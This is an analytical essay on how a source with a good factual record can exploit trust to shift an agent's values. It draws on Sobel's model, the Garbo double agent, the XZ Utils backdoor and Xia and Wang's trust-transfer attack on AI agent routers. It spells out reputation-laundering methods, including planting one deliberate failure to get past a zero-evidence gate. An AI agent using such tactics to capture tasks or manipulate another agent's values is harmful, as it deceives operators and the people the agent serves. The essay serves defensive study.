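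Across several versions of Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, about a quarter of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and then lied in the fifth. This earned more than any other observed strategy. Most receivers who had not yet caught the sender in a lie were not especially cautious in the fifth round, although they knew it was the important one. In the main version, 28% of human senders used the tactic. If everyone had reasoned perfectly, only about 14% would have used it, and it would have earned no more than the alternatives.

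Ettinger and Jehiel attribute the receivers' mistake to a simple but wrong assumption. The receivers had heard that human senders lie about half the time. A receiver who takes this to mean a 50% chance of a lie in every round will halve the odds that the sender is human after each true message. After four true messages, that receiver is 80% sure the sender is a machine and sees only a 10% chance of a lie in the fifth round. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a fixed rate of honesty when the sender is choosing when to lie. Laplace's rule makes the same assumption, since it estimates one reliability for all of a source's statements. In Ettinger and Jehiel's analysis, the results fit a population in which three-quarters of the players reason in this coarse way.

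### Garbo, false local news and XZ Utils

The double agent Juan Pujol, whom the British code-named Garbo, is close to a pure case of Sobel's enemy. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, the service spent years building up German confidence in him and his 27 invented agents. The BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* adds that much of what he sent was genuine. His handlers limited the harm from true reports by sending them late. In November 1942 he reported a convoy leaving the Clyde for North Africa in a letter with an early postmark that arrived too late to be of use, and the Germans called his reports "magnificent". On June 9, 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, he told them that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come at the Pas de Calais. The Germans kept 21 divisions at the Pas de Calais through July and August, and seven weeks after the lie they told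 him that he had won the Iron Cross. Garbo changed the German command's beliefs about where the Allies would land but not its goal of defeating the invasion, so this was misinformation rather than value hijacking.

In the second case, NPR's *Russian Influence Campaign Sought To Exploit Americans' Trust In Local News* (2018) identified 48 Twitter accounts that the Internet Research Agency in St. Petersburg had set up to look like American local news outlets, with names such as @ElPasoTopNews and @MilwaukeeVoice. One account, started in May 2014, used the name of the Chicago Daily News, a paper that closed in 1978, and had about 19,000 followers by July 2016. As far as NPR could tell, the accounts posted real local headlines and never any misinformation before Twitter suspended them. Bret Schafer, an analyst who tracked Russian influence operations, thought the agency was saving them to shape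 the story when important news broke. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody saw the agency do it. The accounts misled their followers about who ran them, but there is no evidence that they changed the followers' values.

Many Linux systems include XZ Utils, a free program for compressing data. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending it improvements, most of them useful. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained that the program's lone maintainer was too slow and urged him to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024, after more than two years of work, released a version with a back door that could have let its owner run commands on affected machines over the internet. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to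 XZ Utils, and published a warning on March 29, 2024. The back door had not yet reached the stable versions of the major Linux systems. Jia Tan's record misled people about what the code did and who had written it, but it did not change the values of those who installed it, who still wanted secure computers.

These records took very different amounts of work to build. Garbo and his case officer wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words, and the British had to approve everything they sent. Jia Tan did two years of skilled programming. The false local outlets only had to repeat headlines that real newspapers had already written. A program with access to public weather data or sports results can publish thousands of true, easily checked statements a day. By Laplace's rule, 10,000 correct statements would give it an estimated reliability of about 99.99%, although it would have shown only that it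 can copy public data. The length of a record therefore means little unless the agent considers how hard the statements were to get right and whether the same answers were freely available when the source gave them.

In Sobel's model, and in each of these cases, the source makes or prepares for one large betrayal. Many computer systems allow a series of smaller ones. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) describes software that scores participants in shopping sites, vehicle networks and groups of connected devices on their past behavior. In an *on-off attack*, a participant repeatedly misbehaves when it stands to gain, then behaves well until its score recovers.

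A source can easily exploit Laplace's rule. After eighteen correct statements and no false ones, its score is 0.95. One lie lowers the score to 19/21, or about 0.905, and nineteen more correct statements bring it back to exactly 0.95. The source can therefore lie once in every twenty statements indefinitely, and it can save the lie for the statement that matters most. The obvious remedy is to make trust fall faster than it rises. Sobel's receiver is the extreme case, since it never forgives a lie, but that only works if honest sources never make mistakes. Real forecasters do, and an agent that dropped each of them at the first error would soon have no sources left.

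### Why a normative claim need not cost credit

Sobel's enemy has to choose when to lie because the lie will be discovered. A false wheat forecast is discovered within a week, but a lie such as "The herders' interests do not matter" may never be, because the agent has no later observation to check it against. The consequences of this difference are inferred from the two-round model and are not among Sobel's results.

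Let d be the probability that the receiver discovers the first lie before the second round. If it doesn't, the enemy can lie again and collect the second stake as well. The enemy's choices are now worth:

- lie now: s₁ + (1 − d)δs₂
- tell the truth now and lie next round: −s₁ + δs₂

Waiting is better only if dδs₂ > 2s₁. When discovery is certain (d = 1), the second stake must be about 2.2 times the first, as before. When the chance of discovery is one in ten (d = 0.1), the second stake must be about 22 times the first. When d is 0, no second stake is large enough, so the enemy has no reason to hold back a lie that the receiver is ready to believe.

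A source that wants to change an agent's values is therefore in a better position than a spy. It still needs a good record for the agent to believe it, but it doesn't have to save that record for one important occasion, because a claim about values doesn't damage it. After persuading the agent to disregard the herders, the grain adviser can keep forecasting wheat prices correctly, and its record will be better in week thirty than in week nineteen. It can then start persuading the agent to disregard the small farms too. The adviser never has to make a mistake, so waiting for one won't help the agent detect the betrayal.

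Garbo had a little of this advantage even though his lie was factual. No single day could refute his claim that the main attack was still to come, and the Germans went on trusting him for weeks after the lie had served its purpose. But each week without an attack on Calais made the claim less credible, whereas no similar evidence builds up against a claim about whose interests count.

One good reply is that the agent can use its existing moral views to detect an adversary when the facts can't expose one. Suppose that a long run of correct forecasts has left the odds at 10 to 1 that the adviser is an honest expert rather than an adversary, as in the three-type calculation. Suppose also that one honest expert in a hundred would tell a grain reserve to disregard the herders, compared with half of all adversaries. If the adviser says this, the odds fall from 10 to 0.2, and the probability that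 the adviser is an adversary rises from about 9% to 83%. On these invented but plausible figures, a source that makes a bold normative claim loses nearly all its credibility, even though no event ever shows the claim to be false. Olsson's model missed most of this effect because it has no term for a source's motives.

A careful adversary would therefore avoid the bold claim. It might first suggest cutting the herders' share by a fifth because they can find other food more easily than townspeople can, then cutting what remains by a fifth because they contribute less to the reserve, and so on. Each suggestion gives the herders' interests slightly less weight, and an honest expert might make any one of them. Suppose that when honest experts propose changing the herders' share, they propose a cut half the time and an increase half the time, while an adversary always proposes a cut. One proposed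 cut lowers the odds that the adviser is honest only from 10 to 1 to 5 to 1, which leaves a 17% chance that it is an adversary. Few agents would dismiss a source with a perfect forecasting record over that. After ten such cuts, the herders receive about 11% of their original share.

How suspicious the agent becomes depends on whether it remembers the earlier suggestions and considers all ten together. If it does, it should notice that an honest expert would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of proposing ten cuts in a row, and it should be about 99% sure that it is dealing with an adversary. (A sincere expert with a low opinion of herders would also propose ten cuts, so the real probability of an adversary would be lower.) An agent that considers each suggestion by itself stays only as mildly suspicious as it was after the first.

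An agent whose own views shift with each step is even worse off. After five cuts, it may regard a third of the original share as normal and expect any sensible expert to agree, so the sixth cut looks no more surprising than the first. To notice how far it has moved, it would have to compare the proposal with a record of the aims it held in week eighteen.

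## Trust earned on one subject and spent on another

The agent took the adviser's suggestions about the herders seriously only because the adviser had been right about wheat. *Trust transfer* means using a source's record on one subject as evidence of its reliability on another, and agents often have good reasons to do it. Suppose the grain reserve also buys barley, and the adviser has made just two barley forecasts, one right and one wrong. The agent can learn almost nothing from two forecasts. But wheat and barley grow in the same weather and travel on the same ships, so someone who can forecast one price can probably forecast the other. The agent should therefore count the adviser's eighteen correct answers about wheat as evidence about its barley forecasts.

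Skills are correlated in AI models too. The research group Epoch AI compared how models rank on different tests, using a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests of the same kind, such as two math tests, and 0.68 between tests of different kinds, such as math and coding. Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything. People also transfer trust between tasks. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) reports that people who watched a robot do one task also changed their trust in it for other kinds of task, though by less.

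### A formula for borrowed evidence

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, work out what trust transfer gains and what it risks. They consider a router, a program that assigns each incoming task to one of several AI agents, ideally the one most skilled at that kind of task. For some skills the router may have only a few past attempts to go on. It therefore estimates an agent's ability at skill k with a weighted average over the agent's record on every skill:

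estimate for skill k = Σ(W × n × o) / Σ(W × n)

For each skill in the sums, n is the number of recorded attempts, o is the agent's average score on them (from 0 to 1), and W is their weight as evidence about skill k. The weight is 1 for attempts at skill k, β for attempts at a related skill, and 0 for attempts at unrelated skills. β is the *coupling strength*, between 0 and 1.

If β is 0.1, the adviser's estimated ability at barley is

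(2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 18 × 1) / (2 + 0.1 × 18) = 2.8 / 3.8 ≈ 0.74

Without borrowing, the estimate would be 0.5. If β were 1, all twenty forecasts would count equally and the estimate would be 0.95.

Xia and Wang first tested the formula on twelve simulated agents with four skills. They measured *routing regret*, the average true ability lost when the router doesn't choose the best agent for each skill. When the agents had very different strengths and the router had seen about one attempt per agent at each skill, borrowing lowered regret from 0.176 to 0.107. The advantage disappeared as direct evidence built up, and borrowing between unrelated skills did slight harm. A coupling strength of about 0.1 gave nearly all the benefit, so they used that value from then on.

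They then analyzed the published results of 14 AI agents on AppWorld, a public test in which agents carry out chores in simulated apps. All 14 had attempted the same 168 tasks. The best agent at phone tasks was not the best at payments, and a third agent was the best at music. Choosing the best agent for each app gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for the best all-round agent. Keeping a separate record for each skill therefore gave a real but modest gain, which shrank to 0.01 on a harder set of tasks.

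### One success at an easy skill

Xia and Wang's attack involves two of the apps, a note-taking program called simple_note and a phone. The attacker cannot do phone tasks but tries to get the router to assign them to it. It has a perfect record on simple_note and has never attempted a phone task. Across the 14 honest agents, scores on the two apps had a correlation of 0.86, so borrowing between them looked well justified. For an attacker with B note-taking attempts and an average score of o, the formula becomes

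(β × B × o + 0) / (β × B + 0) = o

β and B cancel, so a single note-taking success gives the attacker an estimated phone ability of 1.0, and another 23 successes don't change the estimate. The router then ranks the attacker above the competent agents, and routing regret rises from 0 to 0.94.

The barley estimate avoided this because the average included the adviser's two actual barley forecasts, which lowered it. Without direct evidence, the average contains only borrowed evidence, and if that is a single number, the average equals that number whatever its weight. The small value of β was supposed to reflect the weakness of borrowed evidence, but weights in an average matter only relative to each other, so they can't show that all of the evidence is weak.

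The attack can also mislead the router's operator about whether to keep separate records. For this pair of apps, the benefit of choosing agents by skill is 0.19 when the comparison includes only honest agents. If the operator also includes the attacker's perfect note-taking score, the figure falls to −0.06, and separate records appear harmful.

### Which defenses stop the attack

Limiting how many easy tasks an agent can put on its record doesn't stop the attack, because one is enough. Reducing β fails too, since any value above zero cancels. Xia and Wang also tried *adaptive coupling*, which sets the weight between two skills by how strongly they correlate in the data. This had been the safest option in the simulations, because it stops borrowing between unrelated skills. But note-taking and phone skills are correlated among the honest agents, so adaptive coupling kept borrowing between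 them. The attacker gained as much as before, because a correlation among honest agents doesn't predict the skills of an agent built to break it.

Xia and Wang could identify every attacker without false alarms by looking for a perfect note-taking record and no phone attempts, but this made no difference until the router acted on it. The defense that worked was a *zero-evidence gate*, which stops the router from borrowing an agent's record on other skills when the agent has never attempted the target skill. It cut the attacker's gain from 0.94 to 0 and left the 0.19 benefit of choosing by skill intact. *TrustFlow* (2026), a reputation system design for AI agents, also restricts transfer by topic and lists "reputation laundering" among the attacks it must handle.

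One of Xia and Wang's attackers fails even without the gate. They call it a "sleeper", but it differs from the sleeper source in Sobel's model, which is accurate until it can gain by lying. Xia and Wang's sleeper has a perfect note-taking record but has failed some phone tasks. Those failures count at full weight and lower its estimated phone ability. With 24 note-taking successes and three phone failures, for instance, the estimate would be 2.4 / 5.4, or about 0.44, which is too low to displace a competent agent.

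An attacker can get past the gate by deliberately failing just one phone task, because the gate opens after any phone attempt. Its note-taking record then counts toward phone tasks again. Xia and Wang found that after one planted failure, the attacker needed 64 note-taking successes to capture the router. After two or more planted failures, it did not capture the router with any number of note-taking tasks up to 64, the most they tried.

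They consider this a heavy burden. But an attacker has no reason to plant more than one failure, and 64 easy tasks may take a program very little effort. A lucky program could need even less. If its single phone attempt happened to succeed, the gate would open and the estimate would stay at 1.0. A program is unlikely to complete a phone task with many steps by luck, but a random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

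One possible defense that Xia and Wang did not test is to start the count as Laplace's rule does, with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure at the target skill. An attacker with one note-taking success would then have an estimated phone ability of (0.1 + 1) / (0.1 + 2), or about 0.52, barely better than a coin toss. Limits on easy tasks would become useful again, because the estimate would depend on how many the attacker had done. Without a limit, a thousand easy successes would still raise the estimate to 0.99.

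### What follows for moral claims

Xia and Wang restrict their model to skills whose results a program can check, such as payments and coding. They draw no conclusions about moral judgment, so what follows is an inference from their formula.

Suppose the target skill is judging whose interests count and the easy skill is forecasting wheat prices. If nobody has checked any source's moral claims, every source has zero recorded attempts at the target skill. For any β above zero, the adviser's eighteen correct forecasts then give an estimated reliability of 1.0 on moral questions, and a single correct forecast would have given the same estimate. With that estimate, Olsson's formula raises the agent's belief that the herders' interests do not matter from 20% to 100%. With the estimate from Laplace's rule, the belief rose only to 83%.

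The coupling strength is also harder to justify than in the phone case. Xia and Wang could calculate how closely the two skills went together because the 14 AppWorld agents had scores on both apps. Calculating a correlation between forecasting and moral judgment would require a set of moral scores. Without one, an agent that sets β for moral claims is guessing, whether it picks 0.1 or 0.001.

Bad moral advice that nobody can check also doesn't lower the score a source has earned on another subject. Xia and Wang's sleeper loses only because its phone failures go on its record, and a sleeper source in Sobel's sense would avoid that.

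The zero-evidence gate would block all of this, because it would let no trust carry over to moral claims. The adviser couldn't get past it with a planted failure, since nobody would record the failure. But an honest expert couldn't get past it either. The agent would have to treat every source's moral testimony as a coin toss, setting R to 0.5 in Olsson's formula and leaving its belief at 20%. Neither a grain trader nor someone who had spent forty years thinking about what people owe each other would have any influence. If moral claims can be checked after all, the gate would open for sources with a track record on them.

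### The case for letting some trust through

The best argument against a complete ban is that sources with accurate records tend to reason well, that good reasoners tend to make better moral judgments, and that they report those judgments sincerely. If all of that is true, eighteen correct forecasts are at least weak evidence for what the adviser says about herders, and an agent would be wrong to ignore them.

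Singer's *Moral Experts* (1972) is a well-known defense of the link between reasoning and moral judgment. In Singer's example, someone trying to decide well whether it is right to eat meat needs to know how much animals can suffer, how farms treat them, and how giving up meat would affect human health and the world's food supply. They must then combine these facts with a moral view and watch for the bias that comes from wanting to eat meat. Because this is difficult, Singer concludes that people who know moral concepts and arguments, and have time to gather information, will probably reach sound conclusions more often than people who don't. That supports listening to people with practice in moral argument, which a wheat forecaster may not have.

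Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, describes and then replies to a broader version of the argument, which holds that anything better than humans at all other kinds of thinking should be better at moral thinking too. Dung cites Peter Railton, who argues from the cognitive deficits of psychopaths that responding well to evidence and responding well to moral considerations may develop together. In a shorter account of the article, Dung adds the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazism. This example is weaker than it seems, because the Nazis drove many leading scientists out of their jobs for being Jewish, and those scientists needed no special moral insight to oppose them.

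An accurate record may not come from good reasoning, since inside information or copied data can produce the same record. Even a source that reasons well about prices may not reason well about much else. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension accounts for about half the variation in AI models' test scores, and considers two explanations. One underlying ability may make a model better at everything, or many separate abilities may rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each.

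The scores look much the same whether abilities are inherently linked or go together only because developers choose to train them all. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for separate abilities in Anthropic's Claude models, which were unusually good at carrying out tasks on a computer but not at advanced math. If developers' choices are the only link, a developer who wants to deceive the grain agent can build a source that is very good on wheat prices but has had no training in moral judgment.

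### Whether better reasoners judge better

Most of the recent evidence on this question comes from language models, and it is mixed. The clearest support comes from *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026). Takemoto gave 75 model configurations thousands of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to hit, then compared their choices with those that people around the world had made in an earlier experiment. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between size and distance from it, but a tenfold increase in parameters reduced that distance by only about 21%. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer.

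A model can move closer to the human pattern and still be wrong. The dilemmas varied the potential victims' social status and physical fitness, among other things, so a model could improve its score by giving status exactly as much weight as the public does. An agent that cares about herders might not consider that moral progress.

*MoReBench* (2025), by contrast, found almost no relationship between how well models reason through moral dilemmas and how they do on tests of general knowledge, math and coding or in a ranking by users (correlations between −0.25 and 0.22). Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for judging the models' reasoning on 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether a research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. In several model families the smallest model did best, but this may be partly an artifact, because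 small models tend to write out more of their reasoning and so have more chances to meet the criteria.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this test underrates the models. They asked models to list the considerations that a good answer should cover, as the philosophers had done. Three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' considerations. This makes the models look more competent, but it doesn't help the argument for transfer much, because four small models captured 81% to 86%. Listing considerations is also only part of moral judgment, since the adviser could list the herders' hunger and still give it no weight.

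Other figures in Zhu and Lazar's article are more favorable to transfer. When the same models wrote ordinary answers to the same dilemmas, the leading models scored 68% to 72% and the small ones 54% to 58%. So general ability does seem to have some connection to the quality of a moral answer, at least when the gap in ability is large. *MoReBench* may not have found this connection because it mostly compared strong models with each other.

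In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested nine mostly older models on factual and moral questions with two possible answers each. The models' accuracy ranged from 53% to 85% on factual questions, but only from 48% to 53% on moral ones. Kim and Flanigan then told the models that experts or most people favored the wrong answer. Models with higher factual accuracy resisted these claims better on factual questions, but no better on moral ones.

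The experiment appears to show that factual and moral competence are unrelated, but the questions or their official answers may be at fault, since every model, including one as capable as GPT-4o, scored at about chance level. The experiment is better evidence that a good factual record does not protect a source from being talked into moral errors. An honest adviser with a perfect forecasting record might therefore pass on a view that someone else had planted.

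### Whether sources report their judgment sincerely

Even if good reasoners judge moral questions well, the agent hears only what the source chooses to tell it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine aims only to make as many paperclips as possible.

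Dung uses this thesis to answer the argument that intelligence makes a system moral. A superintelligent system might give the best available answers to moral questions without caring about them, and if it only cares about paperclips, it has no reason to change its aims. Dung compares it to an *amoralist*, a person who understands morality very well and may give others excellent ethical advice but feels no motivation to follow it. The grain adviser could likewise see that the herders' interests matter and say the opposite because grain will then be cheaper.

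Some philosophers think amoralists of this kind are impossible. According to strong *moral internalism*, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 41% of specialists accepted or leaned toward some form of internalism. If internalism is true, objective moral truths exist, and a sufficiently intelligent system would know them, then such a system would seem bound to want to act well.

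Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. A machine could still say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, but internalism implies that its statement was not a sincere moral judgment. This doesn't help the grain agent, which doesn't know whether its adviser is sincere.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a different argument against the orthogonality thesis, that evolved intelligence always carries values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true, but the values in question are the organism's own needs. A trader who learned to forecast wheat prices to profit from them fits this account.

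The orthogonality thesis doesn't show that clever sources are likely to lie about morality. An amoralist with no stake in the grain could be a very good moral adviser, since indifference to the herders is not a motive to deceive anyone about them. The danger comes when an indifferent source also has something to gain. The agent can't tell which kind of source it is dealing with from how fluently the source argues about morality. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that nearly all of the 13 language models it tested, which varied widely in size, used the kind of language psychologists associate with the highest stages of moral development. Some of the models gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose.

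How much transfer could survive these objections? In the three-type calculation, a long run of correct forecasts left the adviser 91% likely to be an honest expert and 9% likely to be an adversary. Suppose the agent asks whether the herders' interests matter, and an adversary would answer "no" whatever the truth. Suppose also that honest experts are right about such questions 60% of the time. The probability of hearing "no" is then

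- if the herders' interests do not matter: 0.91 × 0.6 + 0.09 ≈ 0.64
- if they do matter: 0.91 × 0.4 + 0.09 ≈ 0.45

The answer "no" is 1.4 times as likely if the herders don't matter as if they do, so it should raise the agent's belief that they don't matter from 20% to about 26%, far below the 83% that the simple rule gave. If honest experts were right 80% of the time, the belief would rise to 43%, and if they did no better than chance, it would stay at 20%. Nobody has measured which of these figures is closest for people or programs that forecast wheat well. If the agent learned that the adviser profits from cheap grain, which raised the probability of an adversary to 44%, the 26% would fall to about 23%.

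## Whether anyone can have a track record on moral questions

The last calculation assumed that honest experts are right about moral questions 60% or 80% of the time. To find the real figure, someone would have to score the experts' answers against correct ones, and many philosophers doubt that a person who needs moral advice could do that. If it can be done, an honest expert could earn trust about herders the way the adviser earned trust about wheat, but a dishonest adviser might be able to do the same.

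### The independent-check argument

The philosopher Sarah McGrath developed the best-known version of this doubt in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) and *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast, she introduces it with ordinary examples. Anyone can test a weather app by going outside, a cobbler by wearing the shoes, and a friend's sense of direction by seeing whether they get lost. Each of these is an *independent check*, a way to test a source's claims that does not rely on the source or on already knowing the answer. The argument then runs as follows:

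1. To pick out an expert on some subject, a layperson must be able to find out who tends to get it right.
2. For the weather, an independent check makes this possible, because the layperson can compare forecasts with what happens.
3. Moral claims have no independent check.
4. So a layperson can find out who gets moral questions right only by judging those questions.
5. A layperson who can judge them has no need of the expert, and one who can't has no way to find the expert.

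If all five steps are true, nobody who needs a moral expert can identify one. The fifth comes from Michael Cholbi, who argued in 2007 that only non-experts need moral experts and that non-experts can't recognize them. McGrath's own conclusion is milder. She believes moral questions have correct answers and that some people may be better than others at finding them, but thinks it is hard to say who those people are. She also told Pierson and Gibert that morality differs from other subjects in degree, and that experts would be easier to identify if moral theorists all came to agree.

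The argument applies only to what McGrath calls *pure* moral deference. A student who believes a history professor about which Nazi was the worst is relying on the professor's knowledge of what each one did, which can be checked against historical records. No such record would settle whether the herders' interests matter.

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* offers a reason to accept the third premise. Some subjects have tests that anyone can read, such as throwing an axe at a target. Particle physics has no such test, but nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works, so a layperson can trust the physicists indirectly. A *cognitive island* is a subject with neither a public test nor a link to a subject that has one. Nguyen thinks morality is a likely example, because an immoral person wouldn't recognize good moral advice and no other subject seems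 to depend on moral results.

The fifth premise is the weakest. It divides people into experts, who need no help, and novices, who can't identify a good adviser, but most people are somewhere in between. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's parents, who are richer than the bride's, to pay more for the wedding. The couple may be good judges of fairness in general, and so able to choose a friend with sound judgment, but they don't trust themselves on a question where they have money at stake.

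This is a good reason to ask for advice, and a hostile adviser can exploit it. The adviser might tell the grain agent that it favors the herders only because it has dealt with them for years. Sliwa warns that someone who worries about bias may do worse by thinking further, because the same bias can affect the further thinking. Heeding this warning is sensible if the adviser is honest, but if the adviser is hostile, the warning discourages the agent from thinking further, which is the one thing that might expose the deception.

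### Whether the demand for a check is too strong

Sliwa also argues that demanding an independent check would rule out too much. Nobody can test other people's eyesight without relying on their own senses, or test a mathematician without relying on their own mathematical reasoning or that of someone they trust. Yet people reasonably believe what others say they saw and what mathematicians tell them. People can't independently check their own moral judgment either, so the lack of a check gives them no reason to prefer it to a friend's.

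The comparison with eyesight and mathematics is not very close. People who see badly walk into furniture, and a builder who gets the arithmetic wrong cuts a beam too short. An adviser can be wrong about the herders for decades without any similar mishap to reveal the mistake.

Sliwa's point about one's own judgment is stronger, but it assumes that the other person is sincere. Suppose the agent and the adviser each get one moral question in five wrong. The agent's mistakes might favor anyone. If the adviser is an adversary, its mistakes will all be on questions where a wrong answer gets the adviser cheap grain. The agent then loses much more by trusting the adviser than by trusting itself, even though the two are equally reliable on average.

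Sliwa asks only for some reason to think that a person is reliable on the question at hand, not for an independent check. The hearer might have seen the person judge well before, gotten reasonable answers to related questions, or received a recommendation from someone they trust. These are good ways to tell wise friends from foolish ones, but a patient adversary can judge well whenever it has nothing to gain by judging badly, and it can earn recommendations by doing so.

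Sliwa thinks people should weigh what a reliable source says against what else they know. If a trusted doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, the patient should consider what they know about cyanide. She also thinks one person's word can't settle a controversial question, since another equally sensible friend might have said the opposite. Both cautions would help an agent that heard the bold claim about the herders, but they would help less with the proposal to cut the herders' share by a fifth, which sounds neither absurd nor especially controversial.

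### Reasons to suspect one side

Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, answers McGrath's related claim that on hotly disputed moral questions, people usually have no more reason to suspect error in their opponents than in themselves. Sherman takes this to mean that everyone should count as an equal on moral questions. Sherman sees nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but points out that treating everyone as an equal would require becoming highly confident that it is wrong, because a Gallup poll found that a large majority of Americans think so.

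Sherman replies that people can have grounds for suspecting one side more than the other even without an independent check. For example, someone who refuses to consider that they might be wrong will never correct a mistake, whatever the truth is. Most people resist new moral ideas for longer than they should, and people without training often misread statistics or rely on stereotypes. Sherman says a fault counts against an opponent only if most people who think about it would recognize it, the opponent would probably have to admit it on reflection, and there is a plausible explanation of why the opponent hasn't noticed it. McGrath has similarly conceded that abolitionists had good reason to think that financial interests distorted their opponents' moral judgment about slavery.

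That concession applies to a trader who hopes to buy the herders' grain, if the agent knows about the trader's plans. Otherwise, Sherman's other signs may mislead the agent. The adviser can welcome objections and quote statistics correctly while calling the herders' customary share a mere habit, which makes the agent look like the one resisting a new idea. Sherman's partial answer is to be suspicious of very new moral views too, until they have lasted a few generations.

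Even when these signs work, they can only lower an agent's trust in a source, because an adviser with no visible faults still has no record of correct moral answers.

### Judging advisers by their reasons

Julia Driver suggests that people can recognize a moral expert the way they recognize an art expert, by how convincing they find the expert's explanations. Nguyen gives two cases of how this might work. In one, an academic advisor keeps challenging a student's considered views with new arguments, and after thinking them over, the student usually finds the advisor's arguments better. In the other, a friend shares someone's moral intuitions but can explain them much better. In both cases, people can recognize judgment better than their own, which they couldn't do if they only counted how often someone agreed with them.

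But whether an explanation is convincing depends partly on the listener. Nguyen points out that people with a poor moral sense are likely to choose advisers who share their faults, and that those advisers will make the faults worse. A member of the Ku Klux Klan, for instance, will probably pick a bad adviser. Nguyen calls the result a *runaway echo chamber* and stresses that it can happen without anyone being lazy or malicious. A malicious adviser could speed it up by studying what the listener already believes and basing each explanation on that.

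Driver also distinguishes people who judge moral questions well, people who behave well, and people who understand the nature of morality. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, compares them to a fluent speaker, a grammarian and a poet, who are all experts in language but need not have each other's skills. A good explanation is mainly evidence of understanding, which an amoralist could also have.

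Cholbi proposes a more modest test. A non-expert should distrust an adviser who gives inconsistent advice, can't say why two similar cases deserve different treatment, or can't answer basic objections. The test doesn't require expert knowledge, but Cholbi admits that it can't show which of two well-prepared advisers is right, because defenders of rival theories may pass it equally well.

The test is more useful against a hostile adviser than that suggests. Suppose the adviser says that only people who contribute to the reserve should get grain from it. That would exclude the herders, but also orphans and the sick. If the adviser makes an exception for orphans, the agent can ask why the herders' children don't deserve one too. An adversary that wants to harm just one group will find it hard to state a principle that does so without looking contrived. The test can't stop an adversary that is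 willing to let the orphans go hungry as well, or one that has a long time to prepare.

Cholbi's main claim is that moral expertise depends on moral theory. Physicists who disagree about fundamental theory may still agree about what an experiment will show, so a record of good predictions counts in favor of any of them. Moral disagreement extends to judgments about particular cases, which would have to serve as the experimental results. Suppose the managers of a grain reserve can feed either 100 townspeople or 60 equally hungry herders, and have promised the grain to the herders. A utilitarian, who wants to do the most good overall, would probably feed the townspeople. Someone who thinks that promises bind even when breaking them would help more people would feed the herders. An adviser who always favors the larger group might score 100% on the first view and do badly on the second. An agent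 would therefore have to choose a moral theory before it could score any adviser, and that choice is itself a moral question.

### Judging advice by how lives go

Some philosophers deny the third premise. They argue that people can check moral advice by watching what happens to those who follow it. Suppose a man keeps quarreling with his sister, and a neighbor tells him it is unfair to leave her to care for their mother alone. He starts doing his share, the quarrels stop, and both seem happier. If nothing else important changed, common-sense beliefs about what makes lives go well suggest that the neighbor was right.

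The proposal called *Feedback* is to check each piece of a neighbor's moral advice by seeing whether life improves for the people who follow it. If a high proportion of the advice turns out well, the best explanation may be that the neighbor has moral knowledge. Observers need some moral judgment to tell that a life has improved, but only an elementary kind, so they could still learn from the neighbor about harder questions. The proposal suits close communities, where people know a good deal about each other's lives. McGrath accepts a version of it for whole societies, since she thinks unrest is some evidence of injustice.

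Acting well doesn't always make a person's life go better. An employee who reports a fraud may lose their job, and in Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, a man uses a ring that makes him invisible to seize a kingdom and goes unpunished. A defender of Feedback can accept some such cases, because the proposal requires only that good advice usually turns out well.

The grain reserve raises a harder problem, because the agent that takes the advice isn't the one that goes hungry. Disregarding the herders seems to have worked if observers look only at the agent and the towns it supplies. To see the result as a disaster, they must first assume that the herders' lives are part of the evidence. A defender could answer that anyone with elementary moral judgment knows it is bad for people to starve, which is a good answer as long as the agent still believes that starvation is bad.

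### When the advice changes the scoring

Suppose that in a lean month the towns, the farms and the herders each need 100 tonnes of grain, and the reserve has 240. The agent gives each group 80. The adviser then persuades the agent that the herders' interests do not matter. The next month the agent again has 240 tonnes. It gives the towns and the farms 100 each and sells the remaining 40 to the adviser at a low price.

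The agent judges whether the advice worked by averaging the share of each group's need that it met, weighted by how much it thinks each group matters. Its old aims gave the towns, the farms and the herders a weight of one third each. Its new aims give the towns and the farms one half each and the herders zero.

| | Month before the advice | Month after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the old aims | 80% | 67% |
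| Judged by the new aims | 80% | 100% |

The agent now judges the advice by its new aims, so it honestly reports that the advice was a great success. Its arithmetic is correct, but the advice changed both what the agent did and how it measures success.

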